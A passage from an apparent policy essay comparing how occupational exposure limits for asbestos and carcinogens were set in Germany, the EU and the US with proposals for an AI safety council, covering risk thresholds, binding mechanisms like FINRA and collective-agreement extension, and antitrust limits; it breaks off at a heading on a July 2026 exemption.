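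Unions' agreements on AI so far concern work, not dangerous models. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios cannot credit AI as a writer or force writers to use it. That December the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, agreed with Microsoft that the company would share information about AI with unions and listen to workers' views. The writers could withhold scripts the studios needed, but the Microsoft agreement gave the federation no way to stop a product. In 2026 American labour groups opposed the federal draft that would have overridden state AI laws, so they already have some influence over the threat of legislation.

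**Developers' own staff** have the strongest claim to a seat on grounds of knowledge, and they have sometimes used their power. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and a few resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it removed that promise from its principles. The staff had no way to keep the limit they had won, since nothing obliged the company to consult them before dropping it. That spring about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were reportedly seeking to join a union, partly over military uses of their work.

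Staff can just as easily side with management against a body meant to restrain the company. In November 2023 the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within days and most of the directors left. Many employees stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares, although some may simply have thought the dismissal was unjustified.

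The asbestos committee had a similar problem with expertise. The doctor at a factory in Condé-sur-Noireau took part in it and, according to the head of the local victims' association, knew the dangers perfectly well, but the factory paid the doctor's salary. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, not to punish staff who disclose risks and to let them report anonymously to regulators. California's law on frontier developers now protects whistleblowers. Such protection makes it safer for staff to tell outsiders what they know, without requiring them to vote against their employer.

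Insurers have an unusual advantage as members of the body. The developer pays for a stricter safety limit, so it costs the insurer little, and the insurer saves money on every accident the limit prevents. But the policy caps the insurer's losses, so an insurer that covers $500 million of a $10 billion disaster bears 5 percent of the harm. Insurers can also refuse to cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering optional exclusions for generative AI. Withdrawing cover puts little pressure on a rich developer, which can carry on without it unless the law requires insurance.

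Some insurers have tried to use their position to influence safety. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in July 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. This could restrain firms that sell or use agents, because they need insurance to reassure their customers. It does less to limit the risks from a model that its developer uses internally or that an attacker turns against a third party.

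**Customer industries** such as banks and hospitals discover faults early and can refuse to buy, but they also want cheaper and more capable models soon. A bank that would demand reliability from its supplier may still vote against a delay. The victim of a cyberattack may also never have bought anything from the developer whose model the attacker used.

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security appointed a 22-member Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, the most ambitious American attempt to seat industry and public representatives on one council. It included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, along with executives from an airline and an oil company, civil rights leaders, academics and two elected officials. None of the members came from a trade union. That November the department published a framework, developed with the board's advice, that set out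 voluntary responsibilities for developers and operators of critical infrastructure. In January 2025 the new administration ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees. The board had a government sponsor and included prominent critics of the industry, but the government could dismiss its members at will.

Companies have also consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. People can say which risks they will accept, and that is a legitimate part of choosing a limit. But Anthropic decided what to ask and what to do with the answers.

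On the council of 12, two of the eight seats opposite the developers might go to the developers' own staff. If those staff sided with their chief executives, as most of OpenAI's employees did in 2023, the developers could block any limit that needed a simple majority. It would be safer to reserve all eight seats for people whose income does not depend on a developer, chiefly representatives of general unions and members appointed by parliament. Insurers could join them if the law made cover compulsory.

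Staff could instead elect representatives modelled on Norway's safety representatives. The law would let them halt a dangerous training run, attend the council without a vote and speak to the regulator. These powers would be worth little without support. In its report for 2021, Petroleumstilsynet (now Havtil) complained that companies were still involving safety representatives too late and giving them too little training and time.

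## Setting the limit: separating the risk estimate from the bargain

Whoever sits on the council will have to agree on an exposure limit. To do that, they need to estimate from the evidence how much harm a given exposure does, and decide how much harm to accept. Employers, workers and governments can properly bargain over the second question, because it is a matter of interests and judgement. The French asbestos committee dealt with both questions in the same meetings, so its members could defend the continued use of asbestos by disputing the science. Bodies elsewhere that set exposure limits for carcinogens have tried to separate the risk estimate from the bargaining.

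### Limits for substances with no safe level

For many poisons, animal studies identify a concentration below which the substance does no harm, and a committee can set the limit there. Scientists usually cannot find such a threshold for carcinogens. Any exposure may add some risk, so a committee that sets a limit above zero may be accepting some cancers, even if nobody estimates how many.

Until the end of 2004, Germany gave 70 carcinogens a technical reference concentration, the lowest level that firms could reasonably reach with the best available technology. *The risk-based concept for carcinogenic substances* (2013), a leaflet by the Committee for Hazardous Substances, the committee that replaced these values, reports that employers treated them as being as safe as the health-based limits for ordinary poisons, although the remaining risk differed greatly from one carcinogen to another.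 The law required firms to keep cutting exposure where technology allowed, but a firm already below the value had little reason to spend more.

A rule that AI developers must match the industry's best existing safeguards would have the same weakness.

### The German procedure

On the Committee for Hazardous Substances, employers and unions sit with state labour inspectors, accident insurers and other experts. It reversed the usual order of work. According to *Exposure limits and exposure-risk relationships*, an article on the trial of the new system, the committee agreed on general risk levels in 2007, before it had a figure for each substance. The procedure, now in technical rule TRGS 910, has four steps:

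1. The committee fixes two levels of extra cancer risk for a person who breathes a substance for eight hours a day over a 40-year working life. A risk of 4 in 1,000 is "tolerable", and nobody should work above it. A risk of 4 in 10,000 is "acceptable", and below it employers need no additional measures.
2. A subcommittee derives an exposure-risk curve for each substance from the scientific literature. The data usually come from animals and sometimes from people.
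3. The subcommittee reads off the two concentrations at which the curve reaches the agreed risk levels.
4. Employers measure the air and take the precautions that the rule attaches to their zone: red above the tolerable level, yellow between the two and green below the acceptable level.

The committee chose its risk levels by comparing them with familiar dangers. A risk of 4 in 1,000 is roughly a farm worker's risk of dying in an accident, or the lung cancer risk of a non-smoker with no hazardous exposure at work.

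Asbestos shows how the second and third steps work. The German curve is a straight line through zero, so risk equals concentration multiplied by a constant:

*r* = *k* × *c*.

*TRGS 519*, the technical rule for asbestos work, matches a risk of 4 in 1,000 with 100,000 fibres per cubic metre of air. Dividing 0.004 by 100,000 gives a *k* of 4 in 100 million for each fibre per cubic metre. The committee can then turn any risk level into a concentration:

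| Agreed risk | Expected cancers per 100,000 workers | Fibres per cubic metre | Fibres per cubic centimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 1,000 | 400 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 4 in 10,000 | 40 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 4 in 100,000 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

A more potent carcinogen has a steeper risk curve, so it reaches the same risk at a lower concentration. The tolerable level is 2.64 milligrams per cubic metre for acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics, and 1.9 for benzene. Workers exposed at either level run the same estimated risk, which was not true of the old technical values.

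The precautions tighten as the risk rises. In the red zone, an employer must replace the substance if an alternative exists, while in the yellow zone the employer may weigh whether replacement is proportionate. Some of the strongest measures on the committee's list, including a ban, were only recommendations during the trial because no law yet made them binding.

Agreeing on the risk level first makes it harder to favour a particular product. A manufacturer that wants a laxer limit for one chemical must either persuade the committee to relax the risk level for every carcinogen or dispute that chemical's exposure-risk curve. BAuA's *Justifications of exposure-risk relationships*, a page by Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, gives the reasoning behind each curve, so outsiders can check the manufacturer's objections.

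The German procedure separates the two steps, but the same committee is responsible for both, and its chairman in 2013 worked for the chemical company BASF. DGUV, the umbrella body of the accident insurers, says the committee bases its values only on scientific criteria, not economic ones. That is true of the curves but not of the risk levels. The committee set the acceptable level at 4 in 10,000 for a transitional period because, in many cases, a further cut did not seem possible at the time. It planned to lower the level to 4 in 100,000 between 2013 and 2018.

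The target date slipped, and Pallapies's 2022 slides, *Exposition-Risiko-Beziehungen für Kanzerogene*, still gave 4 in 10,000 as the current level and 4 in 100,000 as the target. For workers exposed at the acceptable level, the delay means 40 expected cancers per 100,000 instead of 4. Separating the evidence from the bargain did not keep the limit from being weakened by postponement, but it made the extra cancers expected from the delay easy to calculate.

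### From a European risk curve to a law

In the European Union, different people estimate the risk and bargain over the limit. Scientists on the Risk Assessment Committee of the European Chemicals Agency estimate the risk. The tripartite Advisory Committee on Safety and Health at Work then gives an opinion on the limit, and the European Commission bases its proposals on that opinion. The member governments and the European Parliament make the law.

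The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2022) describes how this worked for asbestos, whose limit had been 0.1 fibres per cubic centimetre since 2003. In June 2021 the scientists concluded that asbestos has no safe level, so they proposed no limit. They supplied only a curve relating exposure to the risk of death from lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the organs.

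| Fibres per cubic centimetre | Expected cancers per 100,000 workers | Who had adopted or wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 125 | The EU since 2003 |
| 0.01 | 12 | Governments and employers on the Advisory Committee |
| 0.002 | 2.5 | The Netherlands, as its national limit |
| 0.001 | 1.2 | Workers on the Advisory Committee, and the European Parliament |

In November 2021 the Advisory Committee agreed unanimously that the limit should fall, but not on how far. Government, industry and worker representatives had agreed to use the same risk curve in the study behind the Commission's assessment, so they could argue about cost, feasibility and acceptable risk instead of whether low levels of asbestos cause cancer. On that curve, moving from 0.1 to 0.01 would prevent 113 of the 125 expected cancers, and moving on to 0.001 would prevent about 11 more.

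The Commission rejected 0.05 and 0.02 as too weak and judged anything below 0.001 technically infeasible. In September 2022 it proposed 0.01, the figure governments and employers wanted. The member governments backed it that December.

Parliament won a change in the final talks. The June 2023 deal, described in Agence Europe's *Member States approve agreement reached with MEPs on occupational exposure to asbestos* (2023), set a limit of 0.01 first and a stricter stage later. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2668* (2023) became law that November. Countries had until 21 December 2025 to apply the 0.01 limit. By 21 December 2029 they must also switch from optical to electron microscopes, or an equally accurate method, and choose a limit of either 0.01 with the thinnest fibres counted or 0.002 without them.

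The second stage depends on how laboratories count fibres. Optical microscopes miss fibres thinner than 0.2 micrometres, which also harm health, and electron microscopes can detect considerably more of them. A limit of 0.01 is therefore stricter if it includes thin fibres. The two options may differ less than they appear to, because current methods cannot measure very low concentrations while also counting thin fibres. Whoever chooses the counting method has some control over how strict the limit is, even if the number stays the same.

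Expected deaths across Europe are much lower than one might infer from the table, because most exposed workers have only sporadic, light exposure. The European Commission estimated that 4.1 to 7.3 million workers are exposed to asbestos. If all of them breathed air at the old limit for a whole career, the curve implies roughly 5,100 to 9,100 cancers. The Commission expected 884 cancers and 707 deaths over 40 years if firms fully obeyed the old limit. If the new limit cut every worker's exposure tenfold, deaths would fall to about 71. The real saving will be smaller because many workers are already below 0.01.

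Past exposure to asbestos at work kills far more people, an estimated 71,750 in the EU in 2019. The French limit of 2 fibres, in force until 1987, would correspond to about 2,500 cancers per 100,000 workers, or 1 in 40, on the European curve, if risk keeps rising in a straight line at such high levels.

The asbestos directive is weaker evidence about what happens when an industry is hostile. The EU banned asbestos in 2005, so no producer had a product to defend. About 97 percent of exposed workers are in construction, where a builder can pass on the cost of masks and dust suppression if rivals must buy them too. Small firms still had a reason to resist, but no firm's whole business depended on the limit. Germany's procedure faced a harder test because it covers chemicals that German firms still make and use.

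The two curves for asbestos also differ. At 0.1 fibres, the predicted number of cancers per 100,000 workers is 400 on the German curve and 125 on the European one. A risk of 4 in 100,000 therefore corresponds to a limit of 0.001 on the German curve and about 0.003 on the European one. So even a panel of independent scientists can change a limit by a factor of three through its choice of studies and methods. Officials can also introduce errors when they use a curve. In its comparison of national limits, the Commission mistakenly linked the German level of 0.01 to a risk of 4 in 100,000, a tenth of the figure in the German rule.

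### The American threshold limit values

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private professional association, has published threshold limit values for workplace air since the 1940s. These limits are health guidelines, but regulators have often turned them into law. In 1989 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, based a broad standard on them, but an appeals court struck down the standard in 1992.

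Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, reviewed the association's records of how it set the limits. Unpublished communications from companies were important in setting limits for 104 substances, and for 15 of those the records cited nothing else. Castleman and Ziem asked for written copies of this material but mostly failed to get them. Company employees, listed as consultants, had also led the drafting of limits for chemicals that their own employers made.

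Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, quote a 1966 Du Pont memo on the importance of reporting data that the association could use to set its values, particularly where Du Pont thought a value too low.

Defenders of the values can reply that little evidence had been published and few people outside the manufacturers had studied many of these chemicals, so refusing company data would often have left workers with no limit. Sharing data is also what a responsible manufacturer should do, and the Du Pont memo alone does not show that the company's data were false. One former chairman of the committee maintained that in more than 40 years nobody had suffered serious harm at or below a threshold limit value.

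Thin evidence is a reason to use company data, but not to keep the data secret or let the company's employee draft the limit. A committee with poor evidence could also have set a lower number to allow for error. The former chairman's claim is weak because many cancers appear decades after exposure, when few people can reconstruct what a worker breathed. The association itself kept revising its values, mostly downwards, sometimes to a tenth of the earlier figure. In the dispute over the 1989 standard, critics compared OSHA's limits for 59 contested substances with those recommended by NIOSH, the government's research institute. OSHA's limits were typically two and a half times as high, and at most 1,000 times as high. The comparison covers only contested substances, so it overstates the gap for the whole list.

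We can't tell from the records how much of this laxity came from corporate influence rather than ignorance. That is a serious fault in the procedure, because nobody stated what risk the limits were supposed to allow. If someone had stated the risk and published the curve, a critic could at least have shown which of them was wrong.

### Testing the rule

The cases suggest that a council's members should bargain over how much risk to accept and when firms must comply, but that people they neither employ nor appoint should estimate the risk, decide how to measure exposure, and publish their reasoning.

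The American case fits the rule best, since companies influenced the risk estimate directly and outsiders could not check it. The European limit also fits, since the scientists proposed no number and the two sides used the same risk curve while disagreeing about the limit. The later dispute over microscopes supports the part of the rule about measurement, because the choice of microscope let governments make a compromise look simpler or stricter than it was. But the governments had a real technical reason for their choice, and an expert body might have recommended much the same.

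Germany fits less neatly, because the same committee estimates the risk and bargains over the limit, and the planned cut was still delayed. Separating the two steps protects the estimate, but it can't give the weaker side more power in the bargain. If the industry controls the votes or nobody expects the state to act, a council can adopt an accurate risk curve and still use it to set a dangerously high limit.

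The Commercial Aviation Safety Team handled both the risk estimate and the bargaining, and the death rate still fell. But its airlines, unlike AI developers, had little reason to distort the analysis.

A risk estimate also depends on judgements that look purely technical, such as which studies to trust and whether to assume that risk falls in a straight line from high doses to low ones. An expert body may be too cautious or too close to the profession it studies. The remedy is to publish a range and the assumptions behind it, so that the parties can see the judgements but not rewrite them.

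### AI thresholds without a curve

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the capability thresholds for cyberattacks in AI developers' safety policies. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model adds expected harm on a severe scale, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had no cyberattack threshold.

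None of these thresholds comes with a stated probability of harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores company policies, gave OpenAI 16 percent for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the company does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to its definition of severe harm. The laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's figure for damage is at least 100 times higher. The parties therefore have not agreed on how large a disaster to plan for or what probability of disaster they would accept.

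Setting a limit on a chemical requires a curve relating its concentration to cancers. An AI limit would require a similar curve relating test scores to the probability of a disaster, but no accepted one exists. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for building one, with cyberattacks as its example. Researchers break the risk into scenarios. For each scenario, they estimate how often someone starts an attack, how likely it is to succeed and how much damage it does. They then link test results to those estimates.

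Anterola and colleagues use the same structure to compare company thresholds. For each type of attack,

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

The added harm is the total with AI minus the total without it. An illustrative example for one type of attack shows how the pieces combine:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 15,000 |
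| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
| Harm per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected harm per year | $400 million | $900 million |

AI adds $500 million a year in harm if the developer offers the model to the public. Anterola and colleagues multiply this figure by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. If vetting customers cut the added harm to a fifth, the figure would be $100 million. If the developer published the model's weights, the factor could exceed 1, because users could remove the safeguards.

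Each input is uncertain, and the errors multiply. An attack succeeds only if every stage does. A ten-stage attack succeeds 11 percent of the time if each stage succeeds 80 percent of the time, and 35 percent of the time if each stage succeeds 90 percent of the time. A modest error in measuring a model's skill at each stage can therefore change the estimated risk threefold.

The best public test of such skill is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It serves the same purpose as animal studies of chemicals, but while toxicologists have established ways to convert results in rats into risks to people, there is no accepted way to convert results on a simulated network into risks of real attacks.

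The starting level of harm is also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. To add $1 billion a year, AI would have to raise cybercrime by 1 percent at the bottom of that range but by only 0.1 percent at the top. The match with California's law is loose too, because the law's $1 billion refers to a single incident, not a yearly total. They chose their other inputs themselves and call them illustrative. Their model makes company thresholds comparable, but it can't yet justify a legal limit.

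For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to propose any number. For AI that automates AI research, they propose measuring the pace of progress, setting a baseline trend, and acting when a model departs from it, which avoids estimating harm. An outsider could check such a trigger, but if the measuring body kept updating the baseline, a steady acceleration might never set it off. The council should therefore fix the baseline's dates in advance.

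Risk estimates for AI would also go out of date faster than those for asbestos, because AI systems change. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, there is no settled science of assessing frontier AI. Models soon reach the top of a benchmark, test results leave out their uncertainty, and a system may change after it is certified. The EU took 20 years to replace its 2003 asbestos limit, but a council for AI would have to revise its curves within months.

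### What a council could bargain over now

A council could start with the part of the German procedure that needs no curve, by defining a disaster and agreeing on the highest yearly chance of one that its members would accept from the whole industry. If they accepted 1 in 1,000 and five developers shared it equally, each developer's limit would be about 1 in 5,000. The parties might refuse to name a figure, since an acceptable number of deaths is hard to defend politically. German employers and unions did agree on a figure for cancer, though they had familiar workplace risks to compare it with.

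The council would then have to decide how to handle uncertain estimates. Suppose outside evaluators put a model's yearly chance of causing a disaster between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500, with a best guess of 1 in 5,000. If the rule uses the best guess, the model barely passes. If it uses the top of the range, the model's risk is ten times the limit, and the developer must add safeguards or help produce evidence that narrows the range. Developers would object that a pessimist can always imagine a worse case. The parties could bargain over how cautious the estimate must be, as long as they settle this before they know which models the rule would stop.

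Such a cautious rule reverses the incentive behind the threshold limit values. American manufacturers could gain from a shortage of public evidence because they held the only data. Under this rule, a developer loses when evidence is lacking, so it has a reason to disclose what it knows. It also has a reason to pay for favourable research, so someone else must judge the results. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes separating the people who define "safe" from those who build test equipment and those who run the tests. Industry could pay for the equipment, but only non-industry money would fund the definitions. A levy collected by law would address much of the worry about industry influence, but the article's stricter rule suits defining "safe", the one task where a small bias would affect every later decision.

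Where the evidence does not support a number, as for biological weapons, the council would need a fallback duty. Germany kept a general duty to minimise exposure after its old technical values lapsed in 2005. But firms already below a limit had been slow to obey that duty, and without a number it is easy to dispute how much more they must do. For AI, a better fallback would list the safeguards a developer must have in place before releasing a model whose risk nobody can estimate.

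## Making the limit apply to every firm

A list of required safeguards restrains only the developers that have to follow it, and they lose ground to any rival that refuses. Governments have three main legal ways to bind firms that never agreed to the list.

| Device | What brings a firm under the rule | Who controls the text | How a firm gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of a collective agreement | Employing people in the branch | Employers and unions, though a minister can refuse to extend it | It leaves the branch or obtains an exemption |
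| Compulsory membership | Starting a business in the industry | The association's board, with a ministry's approval | It closes or changes industry |
| Licence tied to membership | Applying to trade | The association, though a regulator can reject or rewrite the text | It gives up the licence |

### Extension by ministerial order

In the Netherlands, a law of 1937 lets the minister of social affairs apply a collective agreement to a whole branch of the economy:

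1. Employers' associations and unions sign an agreement for the branch.
2. One or more of them ask the minister to declare its terms generally binding.
3. The ministry checks that the signatory employers already employ a large majority of the branch's workers. In practice 60 percent is enough, and below 55 percent the minister normally refuses.
4. The ministry publishes the request, and other firms have three weeks to object. A firm with its own collective agreement can ask for an exemption.
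5. The minister's order binds every employer in the branch, usually for no more than two years.

Workers, unions and employers' associations can then sue a firm that breaks the terms, even if it never signed them. Employers who expect an extension also have less to fear from a costly agreement, because their rivals will have to pay too.

The minister can refuse to extend the agreement or leave out some of its terms, but can't make them stricter, so a diluted limit stays diluted when it is extended to other firms. In Germany, a committee of three employers' and three union representatives also has to consent, so the national employers' confederation can block an extension that the employers in the industry want.

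The Dutch majority test counts workers, which makes little sense for AI because a dangerous model may need only a small staff. A council could count computing power instead, but that would favour the largest firms. If five developers held 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent of it, the top two could bind the other three. Requiring a majority of the firms as well would prevent this.

The United States has no general law for extending agreements, and the Constitution limits the kind Congress could pass. A 1935 statute let producers of more than two-thirds of the country's soft coal and unions representing more than half of the miners jointly set hours for every mine. The Supreme Court struck it down the next year in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, objecting that it gave some producers power over their competitors. In 1940 the Court upheld a later coal law under which industry boards proposed minimum prices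 and a federal agency decided. An American council could therefore draft a limit for the whole industry, but a public authority would have to adopt it.

### Compulsory membership in the German accident insurers

A German industrial firm belongs to its industry's accident insurer from the day it starts work and cannot resign. Employers pay all the contributions, but employers and insured workers hold equal numbers of seats on the insurer's governing bodies. These bodies issue accident prevention rules, which take effect once the federal labour ministry approves them. The insurer's inspectors can order a firm to comply, and the insurer can fine it up to €10,000 for a breach.

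The system dates from an 1884 law that also barred most injured workers from suing their employers. Guinnane and Streb (2015), in *Incentives That (Could Have) Saved Lives*, tested whether the early associations reduced accidents. Employers' votes in those associations depended on firm size, so a firm with 20 insured workers had one vote and a firm with 10,000 had 108. The associations were not yet joint bodies in the modern sense, because workers gained equal representation only after the Second World War.

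An association divided workplaces into risk classes, gave each class a risk figure, and shared out its yearly costs by this formula:

firm's contribution = association's costs × (firm's wages × its risk figure) ÷ (the same product added up over all firms).

A firm with a tenth of the total paid a tenth of the costs, whatever accidents it had caused. Suppose a class contains 100 firms of equal size, and a guard on a machine costs 2,000 marks and prevents accidents costing 10,000 marks. A firm that had to pay for its own accidents would install the guard and save 8,000 marks. In the association, the guard would reduce the firm's share of accident costs by only about 100 marks, so the firm doesn't install it. As in Olson's condition, a firm that bears one-hundredth of the harm will take only the cheapest precautions.

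Even that small saving came late, because each set of risk figures stayed in force for three to five years. The Imperial Insurance Office, which supervised the associations, also insisted on calculating the figures from all the accidents since the system began. A firm could lower its contribution at once only by cutting its wage bill, for example by replacing workers with machines.

The 1884 law let associations raise or lower an individual firm's rate, but most boards avoided doing so. One feared that discounts would bring too many applications and leave firms dissatisfied. Boards were also reluctant to divide firms into finer classes. In the association for smelting and rolling mills in the Rhineland and Westphalia, gun drillers had a measured risk of 56 and smelters of metals other than iron had 25, yet both paid at 35. The Insurance Office asked this association for 26 classes, then offered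 to accept 13. The association called this interference in its self-determination and adopted seven. It did not move to 33 until 1910.

Because prices worked badly, the Insurance Office pressed the associations to write and enforce safety rules, such as a duty to cover drive belts and gears. The fines were small, averaging 51 marks for every million marks of wages in 1913.

By 1914 there were 9.7 accidents per thousand workers, more than double the rate at the start. But serious non-fatal accidents had roughly halved since the mid-1890s, and deaths had slowly declined. The increase came from minor accidents, and Guinnane and Streb distrust those figures because a worker might or might not report a bruise.

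These trends cannot show whether the associations did better than the earlier liability law, because every firm in a covered industry had to join, leaving no outside firms for comparison. Guinnane and Streb (2012) therefore compared the associations with one another over time in their working paper, *Incentives that Saved Lives*. They found that 10 percent more risk classes went with 7.9 percent fewer deaths and 12.2 percent fewer serious accidents. A 10 percent increase in spending on enforcement reduced deaths by 1.5 percent and serious accidents by 1.8 percent. The estimates for risk classes are less certain because the statistical method separates cause from effect less well there. They concluded that the associations' tools worked, and that using them earlier and more consistently would have saved lives.

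Compulsory membership thus stopped firms from staying out, but gave them little reason to be careful. German law now requires the industrial insurers to adjust each firm's contributions to its accident record. AI developers may go years without a serious accident, so a levy on them would have to depend on what inspectors find.

### A licence tied to membership

FINRA, which the largest AI developers say they want to copy, rests on a different compulsion, because a broker that is not a member generally cannot do business. It works as follows:

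1. The Securities Exchange Act, as Congress amended it in 1938, lets an association of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, if its rules protect investors and it can discipline its members.
2. Since 1983 the law has required nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to a registered association. Until then a broker could choose to have the SEC regulate it directly. FINRA, which a merger of two industry regulators created in 2007, is the only such association for general brokers.
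3. FINRA files its proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and normally has up to 240 days to approve or reject them. The SEC can also add to, change or delete FINRA's rules on its own initiative.
4. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

Member firms elect seven of the industry members on FINRA's board: three from small firms, one from medium-sized firms and three from large firms. Public members outnumber industry members, but the board appoints them, which weakens their independence.

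Under the cost test, expulsion makes *L* equal to the firm's whole brokerage business, and few breaches could be worth that much. A firm that resigns loses the same business, so it cannot escape a strict rule by leaving.

The design is open to constitutional challenge. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a small Utah broker, for misusing customers' money and securities. While Alpine appealed, FINRA began a faster proceeding, alleging that the firm was violating a cease-and-desist order. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA exercises government power without enough supervision, and that its hearing officers are in effect federal officers who were not appointed in the way the Constitution requires.

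In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that FINRA could not expel it before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court let the proceeding continue, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal. The wider argument remained undecided. In 2022 another appeals court struck down the rule-making powers of a private horse-racing authority because the supervising agency could not change its rules. Congress gave the agency that power within weeks.

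An American AI council would therefore need a regulator that can rewrite its rules and review its penalties before they take full effect. Because that review could take months and a dangerous training run might cause harm within days, the regulator itself should be able to halt a run immediately.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried to do without any of these devices. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. All members had to take part, but chemical companies could choose not to join the association.

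The codes required firms to run waste-reduction programmes but set no reduction targets. Firms graded their own progress each year. King and Lenox noted in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, weighting each plant's emissions by toxicity. By 1996 only 160 of the firms, generally the larger ones, took part. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some comparisons they improved more slowly. That gap disappeared in models that compared each firm with its own past, but few firms joined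 or left during the period, so those models rested on little evidence.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats the arrival of dirtier firms as adverse selection, in which a programme attracts the firms with the worst records to conceal. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programmes in 2003 and found that explicit penalties such as expulsion helped to keep poor performers from joining to disguise their performance.

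Later studies used statistical methods designed to account for which firms chose to join, and they found opposite effects on pollution and accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to similar non-member plants. A companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), found that membership cut accidents by about 69 percent, or three a year for every 100 plants.

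Olson's condition plausibly explains the difference. An explosion destroys the firm's own plant and injures its own staff, while emissions mostly harm its neighbours. The codes may have helped firms do what was already in their interest, without making them pay for other people's safety. Other researchers disagree about the pollution result, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list studies that found such voluntary programmes quite effective.

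The association later tightened the programme, and every participant has needed independent third-party certification since 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his research with Lenox had helped to improve the programme. Certification makes it harder for a member to pretend to comply, but a firm that disliked the auditors could still leave. Jennifer Nash pointed out that firms get many of a trade association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without belonging to it, so they lost little by leaving.

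### Why wage agreements are legal and slowdowns may not be

King and Lenox wrote that the programme's penalties were weak partly because competition law often restricts how far rivals can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement, a restriction that matters for any council.

A collective agreement would be illegal too without an exception in the law, since workers who refuse to undercut one another are fixing the price of their labour. American courts used competition law against unions before Congress declared in 1914 that human labour is not an article of commerce. Congress strengthened that protection in 1932. The European Union's highest court reached a similar result in *Albany* (1999), a case about a Dutch pension fund that a ministerial order had made compulsory for a whole industry. It held that agreements between employers and workers to improve working conditions fall outside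 the ban on cartels, because applying the ban would defeat their social purpose.

The labour exemption covers wages and working conditions, and a union's signature does not extend it to other subjects. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the US Supreme Court refused to exempt an alleged deal between a union and large coal companies to impose high wages on small mines and drive them out of business. A limit on an AI model's capabilities does not concern the pay or hours of the developers' staff, so a council could not rely on the exemption even if unions held half its seats.

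A Dutch case shows how competition law can undo a negotiated limit. In 2013 employers, unions, environmental groups and the government signed an energy accord in the Social and Economic Council, under which power companies would close five old coal plants. The competition authority estimated that the closures would cost electricity buyers about €75 million a year and yield about €30 million in benefits from cleaner air. It counted no climate benefit, because other firms could use the freed permits under the European emissions trading scheme. It concluded that the companies' agreement would break competition law. The government then closed the plants itself by setting minimum efficiency standards that they could not meet.

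In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, without considering the justifications, and judge others by their effect on competition. If three developers agreed to release no stronger model for 90 days, a rival or customer could call it a restriction of output. The developers would reply that it was a safety standard, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. Engineers had banned competitive bidding, saying that low bids led to unsafe buildings, and the Court held that an industry cannot justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

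An AI safety agreement might still survive an antitrust challenge, especially if it were narrow and covered testing rather than release dates. But a company that loses can be fined up to $100 million and have to pay three times the damage it caused, and its executives can go to prison.

### The exemption proposed in July 2026

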